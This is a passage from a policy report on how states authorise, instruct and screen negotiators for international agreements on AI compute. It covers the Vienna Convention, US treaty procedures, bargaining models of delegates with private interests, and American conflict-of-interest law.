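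### Remedies and how long they take

The members could give the negotiator directives, such as not to accept strict inspections unless the host gets compensation. This would rule out Draft 1 as it stands, but the members have to agree the directives before the talks start. For the AI convention, agreeing them took just over three months from the Commission's recommendation. In September 2022 the Commission asked the other negotiators for more time, which in effect stopped EU states from negotiating individually until the mandate arrived, according to Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022). The next full meeting moved from November to January. Hoxtell found that Commission officials had deliberately slowed the talks and that the talks did not begin in earnest until spring 2023. Waiting for the 27 governments' instructions therefore also delayed the other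 negotiators, including states outside the EU that had no AI law of their own.

A reporting duty would require the negotiator to show each draft to a committee of the members, so the host would see the inspection clause while there is still time to change it. This may add only days to each round, which makes it the least burdensome remedy. But it works only if the host has someone who can work out what the inspections would cost, and states that share a negotiator to save staff may not. The members can also disagree about how far a committee may steer the talks. The European Commission took the Council of the European Union to court over this after the Council authorised negotiations on linking the EU and Australian emissions trading schemes. Wathelet (2015) examined the dispute for the court in *European Commission v Council of the European Union*.

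**A veto** would let the host and the state with neither industry block Draft 1 until the equipment maker agreed to pay them. It protects them better than any other remedy that keeps the group together, but it sets no limit on how long reaching an agreement can take. The equipment maker would also have a veto and could hold out for Draft 1 without payments. The Council normally avoids this problem by using a qualified majority, so no single government can block an agreement. A group negotiating over compute could reserve the veto for a short list of subjects, such as inspections on a member's own territory, and decide the rest by majority.

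A member state with its own seat can refuse to join a bad agreement. The EU already allows separate seats for some treaties. On 14 October 2026 Greece, Hungary and Luxembourg signed a Council of Europe protocol on confiscating criminal assets alongside the EU, according to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026). Signing separately is quick, but each state then has to ratify separately, and an agreement that needs all of them has to wait for the slowest. Even with one seat, the EU took 20 months to ratify the AI convention after signing it. At the growth rate Ansari gives, frontier training compute increases about tenfold in that time, so a ceiling set just above the largest models at signature would be far below the largest models at ratification. A compute agreement would be faster if member states had their own seats only for military and intelligence data centres,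 on which the Commission cannot speak for them.

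## Giving the representative legal authority and instructions

A government normally gives its lead negotiator two documents: full powers, which show other governments that the negotiator may act for the state, and a mandate, which sets out what the negotiator may offer, accept and refuse. Other governments can ask to see the full powers but almost never see the mandate. So a negotiator who ignores the mandate can still commit the state, and the government may find out too late to do much about it.

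### Who can bind a state

The international rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers how states make, interpret and end treaties. China is a party. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials treat much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Article 7 of the Vienna Convention lists the people whose office lets them represent a state without full powers. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can take every step in concluding a treaty, including signing it. Ambassadors can settle the text of a treaty with their host country, as can delegates accredited to a conference for a treaty negotiated there, but their posts alone don't let them commit the state to it.

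Finance ministers, special envoys, trade representatives and intelligence chiefs are not on the list of officials who can sign a treaty without full powers, the document that authorizes someone to sign for a state. If the United States and China ever wrote a treaty on compute, Bessent and He Lifeng would each normally need full powers to sign it. Governments can do without the document if their past practice or the circumstances show that they meant to, but a careful counterpart would still ask for it.

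Under Article 8, an act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it, which it can do by its conduct. Suppose a chip expert signs a page of reporting dates while the minister is out of the room. The page does not bind the state, but if the state then sends its first report by the date on the page, the other parties can argue that it has accepted the page.

Articles 46 and 47 deal with representatives who had authority but broke a domestic rule. Under Article 46, a state cannot invalidate its consent to a treaty by citing its own law on who may make treaties, unless the rule was fundamentally important and the breach was "manifest", meaning obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. Under Article 47, if a negotiator ignores a special limit on their authority, the state cannot use this to invalidate its consent unless it told the other negotiating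 states about the limit before the negotiator gave that consent.

### Two signatures that governments came to regret

In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed a document in Doha headed "Minutes". Qatar and Bahrain had long disputed islands and their sea boundary. The minutes let them take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, if Saudi mediation had not settled it by May 1991. Qatar brought the case to the Court that July. Bahrain objected that the minutes only recorded a political understanding. Its foreign minister said he had never meant to commit his country, and its constitution did not let him do so alone.

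In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice considered the text the minister had signed rather than his intentions. Because the minutes listed commitments that the two governments had accepted, they were a binding agreement whatever their heading. The vote was 15 to 1, according to the court's summary.

Officials in talks on AI routinely write minutes. If the minutes of a session on incident alerts list what each side "will" do by a certain date, one side could later claim that they are binding. The simplest protection is a sentence in the minutes saying that they create no legal obligations.

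In the other case, the heads of state of Cameroon and Nigeria signed the Maroua Declaration in June 1975, extending their sea boundary. Nigeria later argued that the declaration was invalid because Nigeria had never ratified it or followed its own constitutional rules on treaties. The International Court of Justice (2002) rejected this. It held that the declaration had entered into force on signature and that other states may assume a head of state can bind the country. Limits on that power are not manifest unless the state has at least publicised them properly, and states have no general duty to keep up with each other's constitutional law.

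Nigeria also cited an August 1974 letter from its head of state to Cameroon's. The Court found that the letter contained no specific warning that his commitments might not bind Nigeria. It also noted that the two countries had corrected an error in the declaration in July 1975, and that Nigeria had not contested the declaration's validity before 1977.

Both cases involved people on the Article 7 list. A finance minister is not on it, so a government that sends one has a better chance of disowning an unauthorised signature, but it loses that chance once it issues unrestricted full powers. It can easily write a limit into the full powers, for example that the minister may sign only subject to ratification. The other side then knows about the limit, so Article 47 protects the state.

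### Why a bribe can void a treaty and a shareholding cannot

Under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can void its consent to a treaty if another negotiating state obtained it by fraud, for example with a false inventory of chips. Article 50 gives a state the same right if another negotiating state obtained its consent by corrupting its representative, "directly or indirectly". Under Article 51, consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the representative, for example with exposure of an affair.

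Article 50 does not cover a negotiator's own shares. Suppose a negotiator owns $2 million of stock in a chip designer and gives up a limit on exports, and the stock then rises. She may have betrayed her government, but no other negotiating state corrupted her. Voiding the treaty would punish the other side, which may have made concessions in return, for her government's failure to screen her. Article 50 also does not cover a bribe from a chip company acting for itself. If a foreign government passed the money through a company or a state-owned fund, the word "indirectly" would cover it, but the negotiator's state would still have to prove that the payment procured its consent.

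A state is unlikely to escape a treaty by showing that its negotiator broke a domestic conflict-of-interest law. Article 46 concerns rules on who may make treaties, while a ban on holding certain shares governs officials' conduct. Other governments also can't see a negotiator's brokerage account, so the breach would rarely be manifest. In practice, the state has to find the conflict before it consents to the treaty. If it finds one late in the talks and cannot replace the negotiator, it can tell the other side in writing that she has no authority over export licences. This would be embarrassing but would count as notice under Article 47.

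### Authorisation in Washington

American negotiators follow the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 State Department circular. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) requires officials to get written authorisation from the secretary of state or a delegate before negotiating a treaty or other significant agreement, or even holding exploratory talks. Officials normally need separate permission to sign once they have a final text, unless their first request covered both.

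The request is a memorandum that goes to the department's lawyers and to any agency with a substantial interest in the subject. In talks on compute, Commerce would therefore see the American position before a foreign government did, and could object. During the talks, officials may not present a position that goes beyond their instructions or announce agreement on a text before they have authority to sign it.

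The memorandum must cover spending, new regulations and, where relevant, harm to the environment. It does not have to cover the negotiators' private interests. Under the State Department's *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023), other agencies must consult the department before they conclude an agreement, but an agreement concluded without consultation is still valid, so the other side can still rely on it.

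Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president needs the Senate's consent to appoint a special envoy or negotiator at the State Department who exercises "significant authority". The president can make a temporary appointment for 180 days without a Senate vote, and can renew it once. Within 15 days of a temporary appointment, the secretary of state must send two congressional committees all relevant information on the appointee's potential conflicts of interest. The envoy could already have held a first round of talks by then.

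When John Kerry was about to step down as climate envoy, *How a new law could block Kerry's replacement* (Schonhardt, Dumain and Cama, 2024) reported that the rule could let Republicans stop President Biden from appointing a successor. Negotiating a compute treaty could easily take longer than the 360 days that two temporary terms allow, so the envoy would probably need a Senate vote too.

But a president can avoid the rule. Scoville (2022), in *An Important Development in the Law of Diplomatic Appointments*, pointed out that the rule covers only State Department posts and has no enforcement provision. A president could run the talks from the White House or the Pentagon, or call the envoy a personal representative. The Justice Department (1943) collected many precedents for sending such agents without the Senate's consent, and noted that the courts had never ruled on the practice. Bessent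 leads the China talks as Treasury secretary, so the envoy rule does not apply to him, though he is still subject to the general conflict-of-interest statutes.

### What Congress learns afterwards

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because it feared that presidents were making international commitments without its knowledge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The act originally covered only binding agreements, but since September 2023 it has also covered some non-binding ones. An agency must send the text of a covered agreement to the State Department within 15 days of concluding it. The department reports to Congress every month and must publish most texts within about four months.

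A non-binding text qualifies if officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. It also qualifies if the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. The arrangement with China on AI incidents looks significant enough, but there are two exceptions that could keep parts of it off the list:

- The State Department will usually not send Congress a text that records the general results of a meeting between senior officials, if someone publishes it within 30 days.
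- Non-binding texts made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies do not qualify at all. If intelligence agencies ran the American end of the channel under their own authority, the definition of an "incident" might never reach the foreign affairs committees through this route.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the State Department did not meet its duties under the act from 2023 to 2025 (Hollis 2026, *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*). The Lawfare Institute, a legal publisher, has sued the department, alleging that it stopped publishing the required texts after staff cuts in July 2025 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*). Even a prompt report gives Congress no vote, and the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign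 Deals It Doesn't Know About* warns that transparency is not consent.

### A chip-counting treaty from start to finish

Suppose three countries meet to negotiate a treaty on counting the advanced chips in their data centres. One of them chooses its trade minister as lead negotiator. The cabinet checks her for conflicts of interest, appoints her in writing and tells the ministries that license or run data centres to follow her position.

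The representative is not one of the officials who can act for a state without full powers under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The foreign minister therefore signs full powers, a document that authorizes the representative to negotiate the treaty and sign it subject to ratification. The government also sends the conference her credentials, a letter naming the members of the delegation. The credentials let her take part and adopt the text, but she needs the full powers to sign the treaty.

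The cabinet then approves a confidential mandate:

- She may offer a count every six months of all chips above an agreed speed, with serial numbers.
- She may accept inspections of commercial data centres at three days' notice, if the other two countries accept the same.
- She must refuse inspections of military sites and access to customers' data.
- She must ask the cabinet before she accepts a margin of error above 1 per cent, or anything else that the mandate does not allow.

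Even a one-point difference in the margin of error for counting chips matters. If another party has 500,000 chips, a 1 per cent margin would let it hide 5,000 of them, and a 2 per cent margin 10,000. If each chip does 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run uses 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and 5,000 in about 58. Neither margin rules out a secret training run, but the 1 per cent margin makes it take twice as long. An adviser whose employer would have to count the chips has a reason to say that 2 per cent is enough.

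On the last night, the other two countries offer inspections at one day's notice in return for a 2 per cent margin. The minister cannot agree to this under her mandate, so she accepts it *ad referendum*, which means subject to approval at home. The cabinet rejects the margin but likes the faster inspections, and sends her a written change to the mandate. The three countries settle on one day's notice and a 1 per cent margin.

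The negotiators initial each page to mark the wording as settled. Initials do not bind the state unless the parties have agreed that they count as signatures. After lawyers have compared the translations, the minister signs. From then on, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, her country must not defeat the treaty's purpose, for example by moving chips into a secret warehouse before the first count. Parliament then approves the treaty, the government ratifies it, and it binds the country once it enters into force.

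| Stage | What the state has accepted | How it can undo an error |
|---|---|---|
| Full powers and credentials | Nothing yet | Withdraw them and send someone else |
| Acceptance *ad referendum* | Nothing until the cabinet approves | The cabinet says no |
| Initialling | The wording, but no duty to follow it | Ask to reopen the text, or refuse to sign |
| Signature subject to ratification | A duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose | Tell the other parties that it will not ratify |
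| Signature that takes effect at once | The whole treaty | As after ratification |
| Ratification and entry into force | The whole treaty | Negotiate a change, use a withdrawal clause or prove one of the grounds in the Vienna Convention |

If the cabinet learns after signature that the minister owned shares in a chip designer, it can still refuse to ratify. After ratification, the shares alone would not release the state from the agreement. The parties can correct clerical mistakes together at any stage, as Cameroon and Nigeria did. Factual errors are harder to fix, because Article 48 lets a state void its consent over an error about an essential fact only if its own conduct did not contribute to the error. A government that miscounted its own chips would probably still be bound by the agreement.

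### If the result is only a political commitment

The three countries might instead issue a declaration that they "intend to" count their chips. Then nobody needs full powers, and a government can stop counting without breaking international law. A government that discovers its negotiator owns shares that create a conflict of interest can withdraw, though it may lose its partners' trust.

But a declaration can take effect on the day the ministers issue it, leaving no gap between signature and ratification in which a parliament could find out about the shares. Withdrawal may also come too late. If a non-binding deal lets another country buy 100,000 chips, cancelling it will not bring back the ones already delivered. The cabinet should therefore approve the final text as carefully as it would a treaty, and check the interests of everyone who worked on it, before the minister announces anything.

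Even an unwritten understanding, such as the one Bessent reported on military AI, could be binding under international law if the leaders intended it to be. Nothing published suggests that Trump and Xi intended that. The State Department's rules require the American agency responsible for a binding oral agreement to put it in writing, but they don't require this for an oral understanding that is only political.

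## How a representative's own interests change the bargain

Even a detailed mandate leaves a negotiator some choices, and a negotiator with money or a career at stake may make them differently. Economists and political scientists have studied this since the 1950s as delegated bargaining, in which a principal sends a delegate to bargain on its behalf. They have found that a delegate whose interests differ from the state's can sometimes get the state a better deal. Their models also help explain why a government can rarely tell from the finished agreement whether its delegate had a conflict of interest.

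### Why a reluctant negotiator can get more

The theory began with the American economist Thomas Schelling, who summarized it as "weakness is often strength". If a negotiator visibly cannot concede, the other side has to choose between conceding and having no deal. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student and then kept seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

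Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes two ways a delegate can create this kind of weakness. The principal can give the delegate instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them, or it can send someone whose incentives differ from its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver who wants compensation after an accident, because the company has a reputation to protect in later claims.

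A law helps in this way, but a confidential mandate does not, because the other side cannot see it. If Congress banned exports of chips above a certain speed and clearly would not change the law before a summit, Chinese negotiators would gain little by asking for those chips. But Schelling warned that talks fail when one side commits itself to terms that the other is unable to accept. He also mentioned delegates whose reward depends more on reaching an agreement than on its terms. Envoys with a summit deadline and officials hoping for an industry job can both be in this position.

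*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) described international talks as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at Level I, and each then needs approval at home, at Level II, from a parliament, ministries or interest groups. A side's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would get this approval. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

Suppose a supplier will sell 100,000 chips to two states once they agree how to share them. State B's parliament will accept no fewer than 40,000, so state A can get at most 60,000. If A's parliament would accept as few as 30,000, A's negotiator could end up with anything from 30,000 to 60,000. If it insists on at least 50,000, she will get between 50,000 and 60,000, or nothing. If it insists on 65,000, there is no deal. A larger win-set (the range of deals a parliament would accept) therefore makes agreement easier, but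 it also lets the other side press for more concessions. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

Putnam first assumed that chief negotiators had no preferences of their own, then allowed that they may want political credit, a foreign excuse for a policy they already favour, or what they think is best for the country. They can also refuse a deal that their own side would accept. In 1919 perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and the Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations. Britain and France could have accepted those reservations, but President Wilson would not. Putnam also noted that in some mining negotiations the same multinational company privately advised both governments. A chip designer could easily be in that position, because both the seller's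 government and the buyer's need its figures.

### Sharing 100,000 chips

A simple model shows how much a delegate's private interest can matter. States A and B divide the gain of 100,000 chips, counted as 1, so that A receives x and B receives 1 − x. Each delegate values their own state's share but privately loses from a deal. A's delegate loses sA and B's loses sB, so their net gains are x − sA and 1 − x − sB. If the talks fail, everyone gets zero.

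The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard way to predict the result. The delegates choose the x that maximises the product of their gains, (x − sA)(1 − x − sB). The two gains always add up to 1 − sA − sB, so their product is largest when they are equal. Setting x − sA equal to 1 − x − sB gives

x = (1 + sA − sB)/2

Each delegate then gains (1 − sA − sB)/2, which is positive only if sA + sB is below 1. Otherwise, at least one delegate would lose by signing.

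| Delegates' interests | sA | sB | Chips for A | Chips for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a private stake | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| A's delegate loses from a deal | 0.2 | 0 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| A's delegate profits from a deal | −0.2 | 0 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Both lose heavily from a deal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

If A's delegate owns shares in a local chipmaker that would lose customers to the imported chips, sA might be 0.2, meaning that the loss matters as much to her as 20,000 chips for her country. B's delegate then has to offer more to get her to sign. State A gets 10,000 more chips than under an even split and does not bear her loss.

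If she instead expects a job with the company that will install the chips, sA might be −0.2. She would lose the job as well as the chips if the talks failed, so B's delegate can hold out for 60,000. Her country gets 10,000 fewer chips than it would have with a disinterested delegate.

When both delegates lose 0.6, each needs at least 60,000 chips to break even, but there are only 100,000. The talks fail, although both states would have been better off with 50,000 chips each.

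Nash's solution follows from four assumptions:

- The bargainers do not pass up a deal that would make one of them better off and neither worse off.
- Bargainers in identical positions gain equally.
- The units in which each bargainer measures gains make no difference.
- Removing an option that they would not have chosen does not change the result.

The model's least realistic assumption is that each delegate knows the other's private stake. A delegate who hides her shares from her own government will probably try to hide them from the other side too. If B's delegate believes she has no stake, he may expect an even split. But a foreign intelligence service may find the shares before her own government does. She may also concede more than she has to because she is afraid of losing the deal.

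The prediction doesn't depend entirely on Nash's method. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models bargainers who, as Schelling described, lose something if they back down from their demands. When that loss is very large, the model leads to a solution named after the economist Ehud Kalai. The simplest version of this solution gives both bargainers equal gains, which here produces the same division of the chips.

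### If every state sends a reluctant delegate

State A does better with a delegate who dislikes the deal, so its government may be tempted to choose one. Economists call this strategic delegation. But State B can do the same, and if both delegates privately lose 0.4 from signing, the chips are again split evenly and neither state has gained from its choice. Each delegate now gains only 0.1 overall from signing, so a small misjudgement on either side could end the talks.

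Segendorff (1996), in *Delegation and Threat in bargaining*, analysed two principals whose delegates bargain over a public good, which benefits both sides whoever pays for it. Both principals choose delegates with preferences unlike their own, and at least one ends up worse off than if neither had delegated. Both do worse when the delegates may also decide what their own side contributes if the talks fail, and the result can then be worse than having no talks at all. So a lead negotiator needs authority over what the state promises, but the cabinet should probably keep the decision on what the state will do without a deal. Governments may not want to keep that decision. In Segendorff (1998), *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, the principals choose delegates who care relatively little about the public good and give them full power.

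Pollution treaties have the same problem. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005) found in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* that voters have a reason to elect politicians who are less green than they are. Spycher and Winkler (2020) write in *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* that such a politician commits the country to a lower pollution tax and shifts the burden of a cleaner environment to other countries. Buchholz and colleagues found that in the extreme case, where pollution is fully global, the elected politicians ignore the environment and their agreement achieves nothing. Voters can even be better off if governments cannot negotiate, because they may then elect greener politicians.

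A cap on training compute would be similar if a dangerous model built in one country could harm every country. Each government could send someone who thinks the danger is small, hoping the others will accept the stricter limits. If they all did this, their delegates might agree on a cap so high that it restricted nobody. A conflict-of-interest check might find nothing, because none of these delegates would need to own any shares.

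Other models give less pessimistic results. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* examines two dissimilar countries that cannot compensate each other. Voters in one country elect a greener government than the median voter would like, and voters in the other elect a less green one, but the agreement still leaves pollution lower than it would be without cooperation.

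Spycher and Winkler found that delegation can make a weak treaty strong. In their model, members of a treaty take account of only a fraction of the damage they do to each other. If the fraction is a half, a government can make up for this by sending a delegate who weighs the damage twice as heavily as the government does. The right delegates can bring every country into an agreement that achieves everything their governments want. But this works only if the delegates decide whether to join the treaty as well as how much to pollute, and if everyone knows everyone else's preferences.

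Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, found that principals choose more cautious delegates when the voting rule requires a larger majority. When a smaller majority is enough, an enthusiastic delegate has a better chance of joining the winning coalition. A reluctant representative is therefore more likely to help a state in a two-state chip deal, which needs both signatures, than in a body that can outvote that state.

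### Evidence from experiments

Laboratory experiments confirm that delegates change bargains, though not always in the way Schelling's theory predicts. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether or not they had to use one. Commitment could not explain this, because proposers were not using their delegates to commit to anything. Responders who delegated without being observed got a smaller share, because their delegates seemed readier to accept a tough offer.

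That last result conflicts with *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, a theoretical paper in which the responder benefits from hiding the delegate's decision rule. The two set-ups differ, but a government should not rely on secrecy to protect it when its delegate has a private stake.

In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter and colleagues (2000) ask why face-to-face bargaining works very well in the laboratory but often seems to break down in the real world. Their explanation is that real bargaining usually takes place between agents. This fits the case above in which two reluctant delegates lose a deal that both states wanted. Neither experiment measured how a negotiator's career or shareholdings affect a treaty, so they are only indirect evidence about talks on compute.

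### A choice between two packages

In the chip-sharing model, more for one state means less for the other. Real talks cover several subjects at once, so a delegate can favour herself by choosing one combination over another. Suppose a chip-exporting state could get either of two packages, with these invented values:

| Package | Value to the state | Private value to the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict verification | 10 | 0 |
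| Weak verification and more export licences | 8 | 4 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

The delegate owns shares in a chip designer that would sell more under the extra licences. Let w be the weight she gives to her private gain compared with her country's. Strict verification is worth 10 to her and weak verification is worth 8 + 4w, so she prefers the weak package if w is above 0.5. At 0.5, she values two points for herself as much as one point for her country, so she can choose the package that is worse for her country even if she gives its gains more weight than her own.

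Her country still gets 8, which is much better than no deal. Her government can truthfully tell parliament that the agreement is worth having, and she may never have mentioned that strict verification was available. An honest delegate who valued the licences more than the inspections would have agreed to the same text.

The division of chips is no better as evidence. State A gets 40,000 chips whether its own delegate secretly profits by 0.2 or its delegate has no personal stake and State B's delegate loses 0.2. If both delegates profit by 0.2, the split is even. An investigator who had only the result could therefore suspect an honest delegate or miss that both delegates had conflicts of interest.

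A negotiator's motives can be hard to see even when no private money is involved. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to extra government spending after appearing reluctant to the end. According to Putnam, only his closest advisers suspected that he had wanted the policy and had let the other leaders push him into it.

Governments therefore have to check interests before the talks. They cannot measure w, which depends on what the delegate cares about, but they can find her shares and make her sell them. If she sold three-quarters of them, her private gain would fall from 4 to 1. She would then choose the weak package only if w were above 2, meaning that she cared more than twice as much about her own gain as about her country's. Ethics rules have reason to tolerate small shareholdings because they are less likely to change a delegate's choice.

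A government can also limit what the delegate may sign. *Delegated Contracting* (2025) models a principal who cannot take part in the talks but decides beforehand which contracts the delegate may offer. If the mandate ruled out weak verification, even a very selfish delegate would choose strict verification, because her country gains 10 from it and she gains nothing privately either way.

But the other side may refuse strict verification. If it would always accept the weak package, an unrestricted delegate with a high w is certain to get the state 8. Ruling out that package gets the state 10 if the other side accepts strict verification and nothing if it refuses, so ruling it out is better on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 80 per cent. At exactly 80 per cent, both approaches average 8, while a disinterested delegate who tried for strict verification first and offered the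 weak package only if that failed would average 9.6.

### When expertise justifies some conflict

A delegate with no personal stake may not know what the packages are worth. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) summarises the standard economic argument for giving an expert some freedom. The principal lets the expert choose because the expert knows something useful, but limits the options because the expert's aims differ from the principal's.

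*Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) applied this to diplomacy. In its model, a foreign country makes offers to a leader who doesn't know what an agreement will cost to carry out. The leader can negotiate personally or send a diplomat who knows the cost but also wants credit for making a deal. The diplomat accepts worse terms than the leader would, but signs only when the cost is low enough. A leader who negotiates personally sometimes gets better terms but may agree to something ruinously expensive.

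The leader can still benefit. Suppose a country receives an offer worth 6 if it agrees to put meters on its chips. The meters will cost the country either 2 or 9, with equal probability, and only an engineer with ties to a chip designer knows which. A leader who accepts without knowing gains 4 or loses 3, an average gain of 0.5. If the engineer negotiates instead, she gets an offer of only 5. She also privately gains 1 from any deal and values that as much as a gain of 1 for her country. She signs if the cost is 2 and refuses if it is 9, so her country gains 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.5.

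The country does three times as well with her as without her, despite her conflict of interest and the worse terms. But if her private gain were above 4, she would sign even when the meters cost 9, and her country would lose 0.5 on average. With a disinterested expert who got the full 6, the country would gain 2 on average, so a government should look for one first, though that may be difficult in such a concentrated industry.

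Kosterina cites the Iranian nuclear talks as an example that fits her model. Negotiators close to the Supreme Leader made little progress. After Hassan Rouhani became president in 2013, his foreign minister, Javad Zarif, was keener on an agreement, and the parties reached one in 2015. This one case is weak support, since much else changed in those years. Her model best suits talks between unequal powers, because only one side makes offers. It is still useful for judging when a delegate helps. The benefit of sending one comes early, so if the talks drag on, the leader is probably gaining nothing from the delegate's expertise.

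Commitment is a weaker reason than expertise for accepting a conflict of interest in talks on compute. It applies only if the delegate is visibly reluctant to make a deal, and someone with shares in a chip exporter will usually be keen to sell. A government can instead commit itself by appointing a known sceptic or passing a law, without relying on anyone's private financial interests.

The expertise argument is a good reason to consult the engineer, but she doesn't necessarily have to sign the agreement. In the example she would not want a deal if the meters cost 9, so she has no reason to lie about the cost. If she told the leader the truth and he negotiated for the full 6, the country would average 2. However, Kosterina found that the delegate in her model stops giving informative advice if doing so is even slightly burdensome. A government that wants an expert's knowledge without giving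 her the power to sign should therefore pay for the advice and get a second estimate from someone with no stake in the deal.

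## Screening the representative for conflicts of interest

Before the talks, a government has to find out what a candidate owns, who employs her spouse and which companies have offered her a job, because a conflict of interest is hard to detect or undo once an agreement exists.

### The procedure in five steps

The United States, Britain and France screen officials differently, but a government could combine the useful parts of their practice:

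1. The candidate lists her shares, funds, debts, jobs and clients, any talks about a future job and any payment from a foreign government. She adds the interests of her spouse, her children and any employer she is on leave from. For a private fund she names the companies it owns, because an ethics office can't judge a fund by its name.
2. Officials who know the subject go through the agenda clause by clause and write down which companies would gain or lose. For a chip registry, these would include chip designers, factories, cloud companies and whoever makes the tracking hardware. They compare the companies with the candidate's list.
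3. For each match, the government has her sell the interest, keeps her out of that subject, grants a waiver (official permission to work on it anyway) or picks someone else.
4. The government publishes the interests and what it did about them, so that people who know the industry can point out what officials missed.
5. It repeats the check whenever the agenda changes.

Selling is the best remedy for listed shares because it ends the conflict that day. Recusal suits an adviser better than a lead negotiator. If a lead is recused from export licences, one of ten subjects under negotiation, a deputy can handle them. But if the other side offers stricter inspections in return for more licences, the lead can't weigh the offer without breaking her recusal. A waiver makes sense when the interest is small and the candidate knows something that few others do. If the interest is large and the candidate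 can't sell it, as with a spouse's job, the government should usually choose someone else.

A state can easily forget to repeat the check when the agenda changes. For example, a negotiator's Nvidia shares would have mattered fairly little in the US-China talks of September 2026, which left out chip export controls. If Chinese officials had raised the controls in November, the same shares would have been a serious conflict of interest.

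### What American law forbids

The main American rule is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. It bars executive branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the statute can apply to an official who only advises the lead negotiator.

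Some other people's interests count as the official's own. According to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a summary of the law, these are the interests of:

- a spouse or minor child
- a general partner
- an organisation where the official is an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
- anyone with whom the official is negotiating, or has arranged, a future job

The list does not include an adult son's shares or a job that an official only hopes to get. A negotiator who goes easy on a chip designer in the hope of an offer therefore breaks no rule here until she starts discussing a job.

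The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016). A licence to export a company's chips has such an effect on the company, but a speech about the importance of AI does not, even if the share price rises afterwards.

The meaning of "particular matter" is harder to settle. The Code of Federal Regulations limits the term to matters that focus on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. A rule for chip designers would qualify even if it named none of them, but section 208 doesn't apply to a broad policy that affects a large and diverse group.

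Officials may keep small holdings of publicly traded shares. The limits are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, and they include shares owned by a spouse or minor child:

| Matter | Example | What the official may keep |
|---|---|---|
| The company is a party | A deal that lets a named designer export chips | $15,000 in all the parties together |
| The company is affected but is not a party | The same deal, if the official owns shares in a rival designer | $25,000 in all the affected companies together |
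| A class of companies, none of them a party | A rule for all chip designers | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all of them |
| Broad policy | General principles for the use of AI | No limit under section 208 |

The limit for parties was $5,000 until 2002, when the Office of Government Ethics raised it to $15,000 (*67 FR 12443*, 2002). An official may keep any amount in diversified mutual funds and up to $50,000 in funds that concentrate on an affected sector. Because the limits depend on market value, an official can exceed them without buying anything. If she owns $12,000 of a chip company's shares and the price rises by more than 25 per cent during the talks, she is over the $15,000 limit.

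Section 208 does not apply to the president or vice-president, because Congress excluded them from its definition of covered officials. When Trump settles something with Xi in person, the statute applies to Bessent but not to Trump. The exemption has a practical basis, since nobody else can make the president's decisions if he recuses himself. But it leaves the official with the most power to commit the country exempt from its main conflict-of-interest statute, though bribery law still applies.

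Conflict-of-interest rules cover special government employees, who serve at most 130 days in a year and may keep outside work. If an engineer advises the government part-time while working for a cloud company, that company's financial interests count as hers.

### When a waiver is possible

The official who appoints a negotiator can waive section 208 for her in writing, but only if she has fully disclosed the interest and has not yet worked on the matter. The official must also find that the interest is too small to be likely to affect her integrity. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, received waivers as a special government employee.

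A looser standard exists for some special government employees who serve on advisory committees. As The Federal Criminal Attorneys' *18 U.S.C. § 208* quotes it, the official must certify that the need for the person's services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest". The cloud engineer could probably meet that standard on a committee about chip metering, because few people understand the subject. If she led the negotiations, she would have to meet the stricter one. (A separate law exempts some company people who represent the United States at telecommunications conferences.)

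An appointing official may compare the interest with the candidate's total wealth. A $40,000 holding is 20 per cent of the wealth of someone worth $200,000, but 0.5 per cent for someone worth $8 million. A rich candidate can therefore get a waiver more easily for the same shares, which is logical but looks bad. Publishing the reasons for a waiver would help by letting Congress and other governments judge them.

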